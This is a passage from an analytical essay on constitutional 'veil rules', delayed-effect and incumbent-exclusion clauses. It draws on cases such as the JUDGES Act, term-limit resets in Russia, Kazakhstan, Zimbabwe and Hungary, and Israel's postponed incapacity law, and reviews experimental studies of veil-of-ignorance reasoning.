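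### Who controls the timing

A phase-in can't make a decision impartial if one side can wait until it knows who has won. The bill's design did not stop House leaders from waiting for the election result, then passing the bill if their candidate won or dropping it if he lost. With even odds, passing the bill in September gave Republicans an expected lead of zero seats. Waiting gave them a 50 percent chance of a 25-seat lead and a 50 percent chance of no bill, for an expected lead of 12.5 seats, provided that Biden would sign.

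A starting date tied to the bill's passage would have removed most of this advantage. Suppose the first batch of judges had to wait until the winner of the next presidential election after Congress passed the bill took office. If the House had voted in September 2024, the first judges would have arrived in 2025. A vote in December would have pushed them back to 2029, and House leaders would have gained nothing from Trump's victory. But the courts would have had to wait too. Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, complained that Democrats wanted to wait four years to fix something everyone knew needed fixing.

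Congress could also change such a formula in the final bill, because one statute can't stop a later one from setting a different date. Only a constitutional rule could reliably prevent that. For the same reason, a later Congress could have repealed or brought forward the remaining batches if it disliked the president who was due to fill them. A long phase-in therefore also needs some protection against later changes.

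Since then, the dispute has largely been about the starting date. Issa reintroduced his bill in 2025, and the House Judiciary Committee approved it by 16 votes to 11, with one Democrat in favor, according to ABA Journal's *Bill to create 66 new federal judgeships advances*. Trump would again have made the first appointments. A Democratic alternative would create 63 permanent judgeships and one temporary judgeship over ten years, starting in 2029, according to Congress Docket's *JUDGES Act of 2025* (2025). Legislators would again not know which president would make the first appointments. But the date would again be fixed, so either party could try to postpone the vote until after the 2028 election.

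Meanwhile, the courts' need for judges has grown. U.S. Courts' *The Courts and Congress* reports that the Judicial Conference raised its request to 69 district judgeships in March 2025. In April 2026, House leaders were waiting for the result of bipartisan talks in the Senate, according to the Federal Bar Association (2026), a lawyers' organization. By May, Young was working on a revised bill, but the association's *Government Relations Update* (2026) said it was unclear whether Democrats would join him. In July the association had no progress to report.

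### Retirement ages and Supreme Court terms

Some long phase-ins let people know from the start whether they will lose. In 1983 Congress raised the age for a full Social Security pension from 65 to 67, in steps based on year of birth. The change didn't affect anyone born before 1938, and it applied in full to people born in 1960 or later. When the law passed, a 50-year-old legislator therefore knew that she was exempt, and a 23-year-old voter knew that she would have to wait until 2027 for a full pension.

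The delay gave workers time to plan, which is a good reason for a phase-in. It also made the reform easier to pass, because few people fight hard over money they will lose in 42 years. At a discount rate of 5 percent, losing $1,000 that far away is equivalent to losing about $129 today, and at 20 percent it is equivalent to losing less than 50 cents. Distant burdens are easy to impose for the same reason that durability is a poor restraint on legislators: people discount the future. Congress used this discounting in 1983 to help rescue a pension system that was short of money, but a legislature could use it just as easily to leave its debts to people too young to vote.

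Proposals for Supreme Court term limits are closer to the JUDGES Act. Many would give each justice 18 years on the Court and each president two appointments per four-year term. A party that won two presidential elections in a row would get four appointments, one short of a majority, so over time neither side could expect an advantage. But if a plan started at once and the longest-serving justices had to leave first, everyone would know which party would lose seats and which president would fill them. When Biden endorsed such a plan in July 2024, the three longest-serving justices were all Republican appointees.

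If term limits for Supreme Court justices took effect two presidential elections after adoption, legislators would not know which presidents would make the appointments, though they could still guess which justices would have to leave first. If the limits applied only to new justices, the sitting justices would control the timing, because they could wait to retire until a president they liked could appoint their successors.

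### Mexico's ban on succession by relatives

The people who write a rule can also use delay to protect themselves. In February 2025 President Claudia Sheinbaum of Mexico proposed a constitutional ban on running for an office that a close relative holds. She wanted it to apply to the 2027 elections, but the Senate postponed it to 2030, and the amendment passed with the later date. Mexican newspapers had already named relatives of sitting governors as likely candidates in 2027, including the wife of the governor of San Luis Potosí. The governor's party was an ally that Sheinbaum needed to amend the constitution.

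The postponement protects relatives for longer than it seems to. Seventeen states elect governors in 2027, and governors normally serve six years, so in most of those states a wife who succeeds her husband in 2027 can govern until 2033.

Delaying the ban has the opposite effect from delaying a pay raise, because the ban burdens politicians. Postponing it spares the people they already know and leaves the burden to people they can't yet identify.

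Still, the postponement let senators judge the principle more impartially, because they were less able to predict whose relatives the ban would stop after 2030. The ban might also not have passed without the later date. Sheinbaum's party, Morena, said that it would apply the ban to its own candidates in 2027. The self-dealing was in choosing a date to suit particular families. A general rule that delayed every change to eligibility by the same period would have prevented that, though it would still have spared anyone already in line for office when senators voted. When a court orders a postponement, the politicians who gain from it at least don't choose its length.

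### Constitutions that can't wait

Delay might be most useful for making people impartial when they write a whole constitution, since they often expect to hold office under it, but Jon Elster, in a passage that Vermeule quotes, calls this use of delay "utopian and probably undesirable". Countries tend to write or revise constitutions during crises, when "waiting is an unaffordable luxury". A country whose government has just collapsed can't wait twenty years for a new one to keep its drafters uncertain about who will lead it.

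A short delay doesn't do much to keep decision-makers from knowing who will benefit. The United States Constitution took effect about eighteen months after the delegates signed it in 1787, but most of them expected George Washington to be the first president. Pierce Butler, a delegate from South Carolina, later wrote that they would have made the presidency less powerful if many of them hadn't had Washington in mind.

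One answer to Elster is to write the constitution in two stages. South Africa adopted an interim constitution to end apartheid and hold the 1994 election, then wrote a permanent one that took effect in 1997. This relieved the pressure of the crisis but didn't create a veil of ignorance, because the members of the new parliament wrote the permanent text and already knew how many seats each party had.

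Drafters could instead put most of a constitution into force immediately and delay only the parts that would benefit them, such as longer terms or larger pensions. Elster's objection is much weaker against this approach, because even a country in crisis can usually wait for such changes. The objection is stronger when the delayed provision is an emergency power, because the country may need it immediately, even if the drafters know exactly who will use it first.

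## Term limits and other rule changes that include or exempt the incumbent

Lengthening a term is an obvious change to delay, because everyone who votes on it knows who is in office. Anyone who changes a term limit has to decide how the new limit applies to the incumbent. It can count the terms he has already served or restart his count at zero. He can also stay under the old limit, which exempts him from a stricter new one and denies him the benefit of a looser one.

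| How the change treats the incumbent | If the limit becomes stricter | If the limit becomes looser |
|---|---|---|
| It applies to him and counts his past terms | A known person loses | A known person gains |
| It applies to him but restarts his count | A known person escapes the limit for now | A known person gains even more time |
| It applies only to his successors | Nobody can be sure who will lose | Nobody can be sure who will gain |

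Only the rule in the bottom row creates uncertainty about who will benefit. Suppose a country allows presidents two four-year terms, and its president is near the end of his second. His party has a 70 percent chance of winning the next election if he can run and a 50 percent chance if he can't. Every legislator knows that letting him run would raise his party's chance by 20 percentage points. If the change applies only to his successors, the first president who might use a third term is whoever wins the next two elections. That president could come from either party, so legislators on both sides have to consider whether they would want a popular opponent to stay for twelve years.

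This exclusion is only a conflict-of-interest rule for the incumbent, but it is closer to a veil of ignorance for the legislators, who are less certain who will benefit. They can probably guess, however, if the incumbent has already chosen a popular young successor.

### Truman's exemption and the Ogles resolution

The Twenty-Second Amendment to the United States Constitution exempted the incumbent president from its term limit. Franklin Roosevelt had won four presidential elections, and in March 1947 a Republican Congress proposed that nobody should win more than two. Anyone who had served more than two years of another president's term could win only one. Harry Truman had taken over less than three months into Roosevelt's fourth term, so after his victory in 1948 this rule would have kept him out of the 1952 election. But the amendment didn't apply to whoever was president when Congress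 proposed it. Truman could still run, and he dropped out only after losing the New Hampshire primary.

Many Republicans clearly had Roosevelt in mind when they voted for the Twenty-second Amendment. But Roosevelt was dead and Truman was exempt, so they couldn't use it to remove any opponent they expected to face. The first president it barred from running again was Dwight Eisenhower, a Republican.

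In January 2025, Representative Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican, proposed an amendment that would have done nearly the opposite. It would have let a president win three elections, but not if he had already won two in a row. Bill Clinton, George W. Bush and Barack Obama had all done that, but Donald Trump won in 2016 and 2024, so he was the only living two-term president who could have run again.

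The class was technically open, since another president could lose an election and later return, but before Trump only Grover Cleveland had done that. It is hard to think of a reason for the distinction other than Trump. His third term would have followed directly after his second, so his opponents would not have had the time to recover that might make a third term after a gap less dangerous.

### Starting the count again

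In 2020, Russia replaced a limit of two consecutive presidential terms with a limit of two terms in total. The new limit is stricter for newcomers, but the amendments disregarded all the terms that current and former presidents had served before the change. The only living people who this exemption covered were Vladimir Putin and Dmitry Medvedev, who had been Putin's placeholder as president from 2008 to 2012. The Insider's *Kazakhstan's Constitutional Court allows Tokayev to "reset" presidential term* notes that Putin can now stay in office until 2036.

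Kazakhstan restarted its president's count less openly. Its new constitution, in force since July 1, 2026, kept the existing limit of one seven-year term. On July 7, at President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev's request, the Constitutional Court ruled that elections under the 1995 constitution don't count toward that limit. Tokayev's term ends in 2029, so he too could now stay until 2036. In 2022 he had said he didn't intend to reset his term.

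According to Kurier Wileński's *Kolejny satrapa w Azji Środkowej* (2026), the old constitution said that the same person could not be elected president more than once. The new one adds the phrase "in accordance with the constitution" to that rule. Official figures give the new constitution 87 percent of the vote in a March referendum, though independent observers questioned the results. A voter would have had to read the added phrase very suspiciously to foresee the court's ruling, whereas Russia wrote its exemption into the amendments.

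Defenders of a reset can argue that a new constitution creates a new office, so time in the old one shouldn't count. This makes some sense if the old president was a figurehead and the new one governs, but little in Kazakhstan, where the limit stayed the same and the president gained powers. Ukraine's Constitutional Court accepted a similar argument in 2003 for Leonid Kuchma, whose first term had begun two years before the 1996 constitution. Kuchma then chose not to run, according to Bulin's *In Kazakhstan, a new version of the Constitution*.

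El Salvador abolished its presidential term limit in July 2025 rather than restarting President Nayib Bukele's count of terms. Its constitution had previously delayed amendments by requiring one legislature to approve them and the next to ratify them after an election. But Bukele's party controlled two legislatures in a row, and by January 2025 it had used this procedure to pass an amendment that let a single legislature do both. Six months later, it approved and ratified indefinite re-election on the same day, by 57 votes to 3. A majority that wins two elections in a row can follow a delay rule like El Salvador's once to pass an amendment removing it.

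### Leaders who have left, or agree to leave

In 2015, Ecuador's National Assembly, controlled by President Rafael Correa's party, amended the constitution to abolish limits on re-election but delayed the change until after the 2017 election. The delay kept Correa from running that year, but under the amended rules he could run again in 2021.

Correa's former vice president, Lenín Moreno, won in 2017 and soon turned against him. In February 2018, Moreno held a referendum in which about 64 percent of voters approved restoring the limit and barring anyone who had already won re-election, including Correa. The postponement had created real uncertainty, since Correa's supporters in the Assembly evidently hadn't expected their own candidate to block his return.

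Dixon and Landau (2020), in *Constitutional End Games*, argue that would-be authoritarian presidents are more likely to obey a limit that lets them return after a break. The break also gives other political forces time to grow stronger. Both happened in Ecuador, but a president who knows what happened to Correa there has less reason to trust that he will be able to come back, and so may be less likely to obey the limit.

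Hungary has also imposed a term limit on a former leader. Viktor Orbán lost the April 2026 election after 16 years as prime minister and an earlier four-year term. In June the new parliament, where Prime Minister Péter Magyar's Tisza party has more than two-thirds of the seats, barred anyone who has served eight years as prime minister from returning to the job, counting all time served since May 2, 1990. The amendment passed by 135 votes to 50 with six abstentions, according to Debrecen Sun's *Parliament votes* (2026). President Tamás Sulyok, an ally of Orbán, signed it within days, HNonline reported in *Maďarský prezident Sulyok podpísal ústavnú zmenu* (2026).

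Orbán's party, Fidesz, called the limit retroactive and said that Tisza had designed it for one man. Tisza replied that it applies only to the future and will also limit Magyar, as Antena 3's *Ungaria limitează la opt ani mandatul de premier* reports. The amendment governs only future elections and time in office, but it attaches a new consequence to years that Orbán had already served, which American courts would call retroactive. He was the only person it barred immediately, because no other prime minister since 1990 has served eight years.

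Counting Orbán's past terms can be defended. If 20 years under one prime minister persuaded people that they needed a limit, it would be odd to allow him eight more. The limit also binds Tisza, since Magyar will reach it in 2034 if he stays in office. But it excludes Orbán immediately and Magyar only after eight years, and a party with two-thirds of the seats can loosen it before then. Tisza's promise would be more convincing if the amendment had also prevented any later loosening from benefiting the prime minister then in office.

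### Clauses that deny incumbents the benefit

Under Article 128(2) of South Korea's constitution, an amendment that lengthens the president's term or permits re-election has no effect for the president in office when it is proposed. In 1954, President Syngman Rhee's party had pushed through an amendment that exempted him, as the country's first president, from a two-term limit. It needed the votes of two-thirds of the 203 legislators, or 135.33, and received 135, but the party declared that the fraction rounded down.

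Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020), in *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, report a general view in South Korea that the single five-year presidential term is too short. They found numerous proposals to change it, but none that would have let the sitting president serve longer, as one would expect if the clause works. The clause may also make a useful reform harder to pass, because the president, who could do most to promote it, would gain nothing personally.

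Zimbabwe's 2013 constitution has a broader clause. Under section 328(7), if an amendment to a term-limit provision extends the time a person may hold a public office, it doesn't apply to anyone who held that office before the amendment. Changing section 328 itself requires a referendum.

In July 2026, Zimbabwe's President Emmerson Mnangagwa signed an amendment that lengthened the terms of the president and Parliament from five years to seven. He had been due to leave in 2028, when his second and last term ended, and will now stay until 2030. The act expressly applies to the incumbent, according to allAfrica's *Zimbabwe*. There was no referendum. The Senate approved the bill by 75 votes to 4, and in the final vote the National Assembly accepted the Senate's changes by 226 to 41, according to The Zimbabwean's *Mnangagwa signs law extending his rule to 2030, scrapping direct presidential vote*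 (2026). The act also gave the current Parliament two more years, so the legislators who voted for it extended their own terms as well as his.

Paul Mangwana, who had co-chaired the parliamentary committee that drafted the constitution, argued on behalf of the ruling party that Parliament could pass the plan by a two-thirds majority because two extra years "does not constitute a new term" (*ZANU-PF Defends Plan to Extend Mnangagwa's Tenure Without Referendum*, The Zimbabwe Mail). Mbofana (2026), in *Constitutional amendments, lies, and the power grab*, attacks another defense, that the new term belongs to Parliament as a whole rather than to any individual. Nyathi (2026), in *Constitutional Circumvention and the Limits of Amendment Power*, accuses Parliament of using legislative drafting to get around the constitution's amendment procedure.

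The critics have the better argument. Mangwana's point would matter if the clause only stopped incumbents from gaining an extra term, but it covers any extension of the time a person may hold office. Two seven-year terms allow 14 years in office, instead of the ten allowed by two five-year terms. Lengthening Parliament's term as well doesn't change that. Still, the defenders had some reason to expect a narrow reading. In 2021 the Constitutional Court let the sitting chief justice benefit from a higher retirement age for judges, because it didn't regard an age limit as a term limit.

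South Korea's wording would have left less room for this dispute, because it covers longer terms as well as re-election. The wording may matter again soon, because Parliament will elect future presidents under the same act, and the lawyer Doug Coltart has warned that each such election could begin a new seven-year term.

The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, recommends the South Korean approach for all countries. Its *Report on Term-Limits* (2018) advises that changes to limits should neither remove a president early nor keep the current one in office. It accepts amendments that prolong a president's mandate, but only for later presidents. Zimbabwe's amendment clearly fails this test. Hungary's is harder to judge by it, because the report concerns presidents and Orbán had already lost office when parliament adopted the limit. The report also warns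 governments against using referendums to bypass parliament.

### How often presidents get around their limits

Versteeg and colleagues studied countries that had a presidential term limit at any time after 2000, leaving out some very small states and a few special cases. They found 234 occasions, in 106 countries, on which a president's last permitted term was due to end by August 2018. For each country, they used news reports and scholarship to write a memo on whether the president tried to stay in office, how, and what happened. An amendment bill or a court case counted as an attempt. They judged informal proposals by whether the president took concrete steps and whether the idea caused unrest, so a joke about a third term didn't count.

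One study identified 60 attempts by presidents to stay in office past the end of their terms. It reports that about a third of the presidents who reached the end of their terms tried to stay, though 60 out of 234 is closer to a quarter.

| Main strategy | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | 40 | 25 |
| Ask the courts to reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 |
| Install a successor the president can control | 6 | 2 |
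| Write a new constitution and restart the count | 5 | 5 |
| Delay the election | 3 | 3 |
| All | 60 | 40 |

All sixteen proposed amendments to abolish term limits succeeded, while eleven of the fifteen to add a term failed. Versteeg and colleagues think this is because the most powerful presidents ask for the most. A president who could barely get one more term would therefore hardly improve his chances by demanding an unlimited number.

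In three cases, the amendment made a special rule for the incumbent alone. Rwanda's 2015 amendment allowed Paul Kagame one more seven-year term and then two five-year terms, as though he were a new president. He can therefore stay in office until 2034, for a total of about 35 years, while his successors can serve only ten. The Venice Commission would let only successors benefit from a looser limit, but Rwanda's amendment benefits only the incumbent.

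Excluding the incumbent wouldn't stop every attempt, because in six of the 60 the intended beneficiary was a former or future president. In Costa Rica, for example, former president Óscar Arias asked the supreme court to strike down the one-term limit so that he could run again. If he had sought an amendment instead, a clause like Zimbabwe's, which covers anyone who has ever held the office, would have excluded him, but one like South Korea's would not, because it covers only the current president.

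The study doesn't test whether exclusion clauses reduce the number of attempts, but it gives some reason to think that their wording matters, because all 60 presidents looked for a legal route rather than ignoring the constitution outright. But an exclusion clause usually needs a court to enforce it, and courts helped the president in 30 percent of the successful attempts. The only court to stop an attempt was Colombia's Constitutional Court, which blocked a third term for Álvaro Uribe. Popular resistance defeated most of the amendments that failed. A clear clause might help there too, since protesters can point to it without waiting for a judge.

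### Israel's postponed law

In January 2024, Israel's Supreme Court stopped a sitting leader from benefiting from a constitutional change to the rules for removing him from office. Israel has Basic Laws that serve as its constitution instead of a single written document. Its parliament, the Knesset, passes these laws, and 61 of its 120 members can amend the one on the government.

Benjamin Netanyahu was on trial for corruption when he returned as prime minister in December 2022. His coalition planned to reduce the courts' powers, which watchdog groups argued could affect his trial. The coalition feared that the attorney general would declare a conflict of interest and order him to step aside, according to The Times of Israel's *High Court delays contentious law shielding Netanyahu from recusal*. In March 2023 it amended the Basic Law so that a prime minister could be declared unfit only for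 physical or mental incapacity, and only by the prime minister himself or by large majorities of the cabinet and the Knesset. The amendment became law about a month after members first raised it.

The court reviewed the amendment under a doctrine called misuse of constituent power. The Knesset uses constituent power, the power to write a constitution, when it passes a Basic Law. The doctrine stops it from using that power for ordinary political purposes by calling a statute a Basic Law. In a 2021 case about a temporary change to the budget rules, the court asked whether a provision is stable, whether it is general, and whether it fits the rest of the constitutional system. If a provision lacks these features, the state has to justify it. According to the Israel Democracy Institute, the court had issued warnings under this doctrine before 2024 but had never struck down a Basic Law.

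That changed on January 1, 2024, when the court struck down an amendment that barred judges from reviewing whether government decisions were reasonable. Twelve of 15 justices held that the court could review Basic Laws in extreme cases, according to the Israeli Supreme Court's *Translation of official abstract of Movement for Quality Government v. Knesset* (2024). Two days later, the court voted six to five to postpone the incapacity law until the start of the next Knesset, after an election due by October 27, 2026. The majority called the law "clearly a personal amendment" but didn't strike it down.

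Three of the five dissenters, Noam Sohlberg, David Mintz and Yosef Elron, saw no reason to regard the law as personal, Israel National News reported. The text supports them, since the law applies permanently to every prime minister and doesn't mention Netanyahu. On this view, judges should look at how a rule applies, not why legislators wanted it. According to JURIST's *Israel Supreme Court hears arguments on amendment to PM incapacitation provision*, the government's lawyer, Yitzhak Bart, told the court that the old law was too vague about who could declare a prime minister incapacitated. The Kohelet Policy Forum, a conservative think tank, thinks the Knesset was responding to the new and worrying idea that criminal proceedings could make a prime minister legally incapable of serving.

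These are good arguments for the law's content, since a democracy should probably not let an unelected attorney general remove a prime minister under a vague clause. They are weaker arguments for starting the law at once, because the majority objected only to its timing. Esther Hayut, then the court's president, had said at the hearing that the question was whether the law could take effect immediately, The Jerusalem Post reported. The dissenters could still reply that postponement left the old, vague clause in place for almost three years.

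The majority based its decision on the improper use of power for one man's benefit, not on the idea that legislators should be uncertain who will gain. But the postponement works much like a veil rule, and better than the delay on congressional pay, because the change can hurt the legislators who pass it. An Israeli legislator who makes the next prime minister harder to remove may end up protecting an opponent. If she thinks both sides are equally likely to win the next election, she has a selfish reason to ask how hard removal ought to be.

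The ruling came too late to put the legislators of March 2023 in that position, since they had voted believing the law would protect Netanyahu immediately. It can influence only later legislators, and only if they expect the court to postpone their laws too. They can't be sure it will, because the court ruled by a majority of one. If the Basic Laws required any change to the rules for removing a prime minister to wait until after an election, legislators would know about the delay before they voted, and judges wouldn't have to decide whom the law was meant to benefit.

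## Whether uncertainty reduces self-dealing, and what it costs

The case for postponing a law like Israel's assumes that legislators will write a fairer rule if they can't tell whom it will help. In *Veilonomics*, Voigt (2015) surveyed the theoretical, experimental and empirical work on veils in constitutional economics. He asked whether the veil helps to identify rules that a large group would accept unanimously, and whether thicker veils lead people to choose more redistribution. He concluded that the central conjectures are unsatisfactory in theory and that both experiments and real-world evidence refute them.

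Those conjectures matter more to Rawls's and Buchanan's arguments than to Vermeule's. People behind a veil might disagree about taxes and still agree not to jail the opposition leader for something that was legal last year. Vermeule needs only that kind of agreement, since his veil rules target decisions that are wrong by any plausible standard.

In a large electorate a single vote almost never decides anything, so people may vote to express their values rather than to get a result. *Expressive and Instrumental Voting* raises the theoretical objection that Buchanan's kind of veil, which keeps people from knowing how a rule will affect them, encourages this and so removes the reason to expect good rules from unanimous agreement. If a small group writes the constitution instead, its members do care about the result, but they know how the rules will affect them and set themselves up as oligarchs.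 A legislature is also small enough for votes to matter, and a veil rule is an attempt to restore the missing uncertainty. But a legislator who no longer has a personal stake in a law may vote for whatever sounds good to her supporters.

### Choosing rules with money at stake

The political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer asked people behind a veil of ignorance to choose a principle for distributing income. The options were the highest possible minimum income, the highest average, the highest average with a guaranteed minimum, and the highest average with a limit on the gap between top and bottom. In a version published in 1990, participants chose before learning what work they would then have to do. *Strategic Choices for Redistribution and the Veil of Ignorance* (Gerber, Nicklisch and Voigt, 2013) reports that almost nobody supported the highest minimum, the principle Rawls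 expected people to choose. Most groups preferred the highest average with a guaranteed minimum, so they still wanted protection in case they ended up poor.

Gerber, Nicklisch and Voigt also ran their own experiment, with 170 people in Hamburg in 2012. In each of 32 rounds, every member of a group of ten received 10 tokens to invest. Her return per token was 1.2, 3 or 5, with equal probability. Before investing, she joined one of three communities. In the first, members kept their own income. In the second, they shared their total income equally. In the third, they shared it in proportion to their investments, which evened out luck but still rewarded investment.

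A cautious person who doesn't know her productivity should choose the proportional rule. If everyone joins her and invests everything, she can expect about 31 tokens on average, the same as if she kept her own income, but with less risk of getting only 12. Equal sharing discourages investment because, in a community of ten, even the most productive member gets back only half a token for each one she invests.

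| What people knew about their own productivity | Kept their own income | Shared in proportion to investment | Shared equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact level | 67 percent | 25 percent | 8 percent |
| That it was one of two levels | 48 percent | 36 percent | 16 percent |
| Only the odds | 35 percent | 49 percent | 16 percent |

Knowledge had the largest effect on the people who stood to gain from it. Of those who knew they had the highest productivity, 97 percent kept their own income. Only 35 percent of those who knew just the odds did so, although a third of that group would turn out to be equally productive. This is good evidence that real uncertainty changes what self-interested people choose.

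It changed their choices less than the theory predicted, however. In theory, everyone who knew only the odds should have chosen the proportional rule, but only about half did. Buchanan and Tullock would have expected each group to settle on one rule, and the groups didn't. Redistributing communities were not significantly larger under complete ignorance than under partial ignorance, though with only five or six independent groups in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

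Gerber and colleagues blame biased expectations. Participants seemed to judge their prospects relative to their current productivity, even though each round's draw was independent. A politician who has won three elections may similarly be too sure of winning a fourth, and a delay rule would then leave her less uncertain than she should be.

People may also choose fairly behind a veil for more than one reason. *Is the veil of ignorance only a concept about risk?* describes a laboratory experiment that separated the wish for insurance from concern for equality. Men who preferred more equal distributions behind the veil mostly wanted insurance, while women also cared about equality itself. The motive doesn't matter for a veil rule, because it is supposed to work even on an official who cares only about herself.

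In another laboratory experiment, described in UniDistance's *Moralisches Bewusstsein polarisiert Fairnessurteile*, prompting people to state their moral views behind a veil made their choices less selfish but more polarized, because some favored equality and others efficiency. This helps explain how Voigt could be right about unanimity and Vermeule about self-dealing.

### Imagined ignorance

Psychologists have also tested what happens when people merely imagine that they don't know who they are. *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) describes seven experiments with more than 6,000 participants. In one, participants chose which of two charities would receive a real $200 donation, which could cure either one American or two people in India of blindness. Some participants first imagined having a one in three chance of being the American and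 a two in three chance of being one of the Indians, as Marketplace's *Want to be fair?* (2020) reports. They were more likely than other participants to choose the Indian charity.

The exercise had similar effects on a medical dilemma and on a policy question about self-driving cars. Huang and colleagues found that neither anchoring (the tendency to stick close to a number one has just seen) nor simply taking someone else's perspective could explain the results. But participants in the donation experiment weren't going to receive either cure, so it shows more about favoring compatriots than about greed.

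*Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias*, a follow-up by Huang, Bernhard and colleagues, tested self-interest more directly. It examined whether people thought scarce ventilators should go to younger patients first, a policy that older people have an obvious reason to dislike. Imagining the veil reduced self-serving bias, but participants' answers did not decide who would get a ventilator.

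A more basic reason not to rely on these studies when judging veil rules is that the uncertainty is imagined, and a person can always stop imagining. In the donation experiment, participants knew who they were when they made the real choice. The exercise helps people who are willing to be fair, but the Twenty-Seventh Amendment is meant for legislators who aren't.

In five experiments from 2023, participants chose whether an AI system should help the worst-off players in a game or maximize the total benefit, and some had to choose without knowing their own position in the game. According to PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023), those participants were more likely to choose to help the worst off in all five experiments, even when they knew that the other players were bots.

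In the donation experiment, by contrast, the veil made people favor helping the larger number of people. The two findings are compatible, because everyone in the donation example stood to gain the same thing, their sight, whereas players in the game started from unequal positions. But a constitutional designer can't assume that a veil will push officials toward a particular policy. Paying participants may also change which principle they choose. In online surveys reported in *Making the Veil of Ignorance Work* (2021), people endorsed making the worst off as well off as possible, a principle that found almost no support in Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiment.

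### Choices that take effect later

Delay may improve decisions without making anyone less certain about who will benefit. *Future lock-in* (Rogers and Bazerman, 2008) reports four experiments on choices that people think they should make but don't want to make. One measured support for public policies, including a policy on gas prices. Half the participants read that the policies would start in the distant future, for example in two years, and half read that they would start as soon as possible. Participants supported the policies more when the start was distant, according to the description quoted in *Beware Commitment*.

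Most drivers can expect to still be driving in two years, so the delay hid little about who would pay. Rogers and Bazerman also found the effect when they changed only what people were thinking about. In a version summarized in the University of Notre Dame's *To think more ethically, stay focused on the future*, people were more willing to accept the costs of an environmental policy when its description drew attention to the future rather than the present.

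This suggests that delaying a congressional pay raise might affect even members with safe seats, who face little uncertainty. A raise that starts in two years may tempt them less than one that starts next month, and they may find it easier to do what they think is right. The effect could be small, since they would still expect to receive the money.

Conner's *Help People Do the Right Thing* reports a finding by the economist Anna Breman that regular donors to a nonprofit raised their donations by more when it asked for a future increase than when it asked for an immediate one. Reiff, Dai and colleagues (2023) argue that committing people in advance has more complicated effects, and point out that earlier studies offered a single starting date rather than a choice between now and later. A constitutional delay rule resembles those earlier studies because it doesn't let legislators choose to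 start now.

### Evidence from real constitutions

None of these experiments involved people writing rules for a powerful office that they might hold. The evidence from actual constitution-making is thinner and less encouraging. Vermeule cites a 1988 study by Robert McGuire, which found that votes at the Convention of 1787 correlated with the economic interests of the delegates' constituents and, less strongly, with the delegates' own. The delegates expected the Constitution to last, but this evidently didn't stop them from seeing whom it would help.

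Strauß (2015), in *Testing the "Veil of Ignorance" Hypothesis in Constitutional Choice*, analyzed the text of Germany's Basic Law and found only mixed support for the predictions she tested. The effect of uncertainty was hard to isolate because the drafting was complex and many participants could block proposals, a problem that most constitutions would raise.

The JUDGES Act of 2024 is better evidence that uncertainty matters to politicians. Senators of both parties agreed to create new judgeships when each party had about an even chance of filling them, and the agreement collapsed once one party had won the presidency. But this was only one bill, and the Democrats who turned against it also gave other reasons.

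People who don't know where they will end up seem to choose less selfishly, at least when the stakes are a few euros. It is reasonable to expect some of the same effect in a legislature, though politicians will probably work much harder than students to find out whether they will benefit. The evidence doesn't show that countries with more veil rules have better laws.

### What a veil hides besides self-interest

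Vermeule's main example of the drawbacks of ignorance is a rule that delays all legislation for ten years. Legislators would have little idea whom a law would favor by the time it took effect, but also little idea whether anyone would still need it. A law passed in 2020 to deal with the pandemic would take effect in 2030. Mistakes would also be slow to correct, because a repeal is itself a law and would have to wait another ten years.

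Selfish legislators who are well informed can do less harm than impartial ones who are not. Suppose a dam will do $10 million of good if the ground is sound and $20 million of harm if it isn't, and the two possibilities are equally likely. Impartial legislators who can't see the geological survey should reject the dam, since on average it does $5 million of harm. The public then misses out on the $10 million benefit when the ground is sound. Legislators who can see the survey will build on sound ground, but they may also build on bad ground to help a friend who owns a construction company. On average, the public is still better off with these legislators if they build in fewer than half of the cases where the ground is bad.

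Hiding a fact that reveals an official's interest does little harm when she doesn't need that fact to do her job. A stock market regulator doesn't need to know which shares she owns, so a blind trust hides almost nothing useful. The harm is much greater when the same experience gives an official both her knowledge and her bias. Vermeule mentions the regulator who understands an industry because she used to work in it and still has friends there. A government can appoint someone without those ties, but she won't know the industry as well.

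Fitts thought that ignorance could sometimes improve politics, but he added that more information usually improves decisions. He listed political tyranny among the dangers of restricting information.

### Less reason to act

A veil may also leave officials with too little reason to act. The framers, who called an institution's readiness to act its "energy", thought that people acted mainly from self-interest and that impartial reason was a better but much weaker motive. Vermeule argues that an official who can't see what she will gain from her decisions will make fewer of them, including fewer good ones.

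Uncertainty about who will benefit can discourage officials from working to pass good laws. The model of the selfish official left out this effect because it assumed that supporting a law takes no effort. Suppose instead that the effort of getting a bill passed is equivalent to a loss of 20, and that each winner gains 100 and each loser loses 80. If an official is 90 percent sure of winning, she expects to gain 82 from the bill and will do the work. At 50 percent she expects to gain only 10, so she won't, even though the bill does more good than harm. Uncertainty also weakens opposition. Someone with a 10 percent chance of winning expects to lose 62 and will fight hard to stop the bill, but at 50 percent she has no selfish reason to fight it.

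Whether a loss of energy is bad depends on how officials were using it. Madison wanted legislatures to have less of it. Defending the bans on attainders and ex post facto laws in *The Federalist*, he wrote that Americans were "weary of the fluctuating policy" of their governments and that each legislative interference led to others. When the rules on property and contracts keep changing, people will be reluctant to invest, even if each new rule is sensible. Alexander Hamilton wanted more energy in the presidency, and argued for giving presidents a personal interest in their office and its powers.

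### Why Congress has most of the veil rules

Vermeule uses this contrast to explain why the Constitution's veil rules apply mostly to Congress. Congress can't punish a named person for a past act, but a president can pardon a named person for one. The Constitution could have limited presidents to general pardons announced in advance, like the waivers of whole laws that English kings once claimed they could grant. It could also have required prosecutors to follow general guidelines with the force of law.

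Judges could also decide without knowing who will benefit. Some state courts give opinions on legal questions before a dispute arises, when nobody knows who the parties will be. The law professor John McGinnis has proposed drawing lower-court judges at random to sit on the Supreme Court, so that those who vote to hear a case wouldn't know who would decide it.

A simple explanation for the pattern is that the other branches have different safeguards. Judges have life tenure, follow precedent and can't talk privately to one side of a case. Vermeule objects that none of this applies to presidents. A possible reply is that a president acts alone and so takes all the blame for self-dealing, while a member of Congress shares the blame with hundreds of others. But Madison thought that Congress would also be restrained, by its two chambers, long Senate terms and large districts. If such safeguards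 make veil rules unnecessary for presidents, it is unclear why Congress needs those rules.

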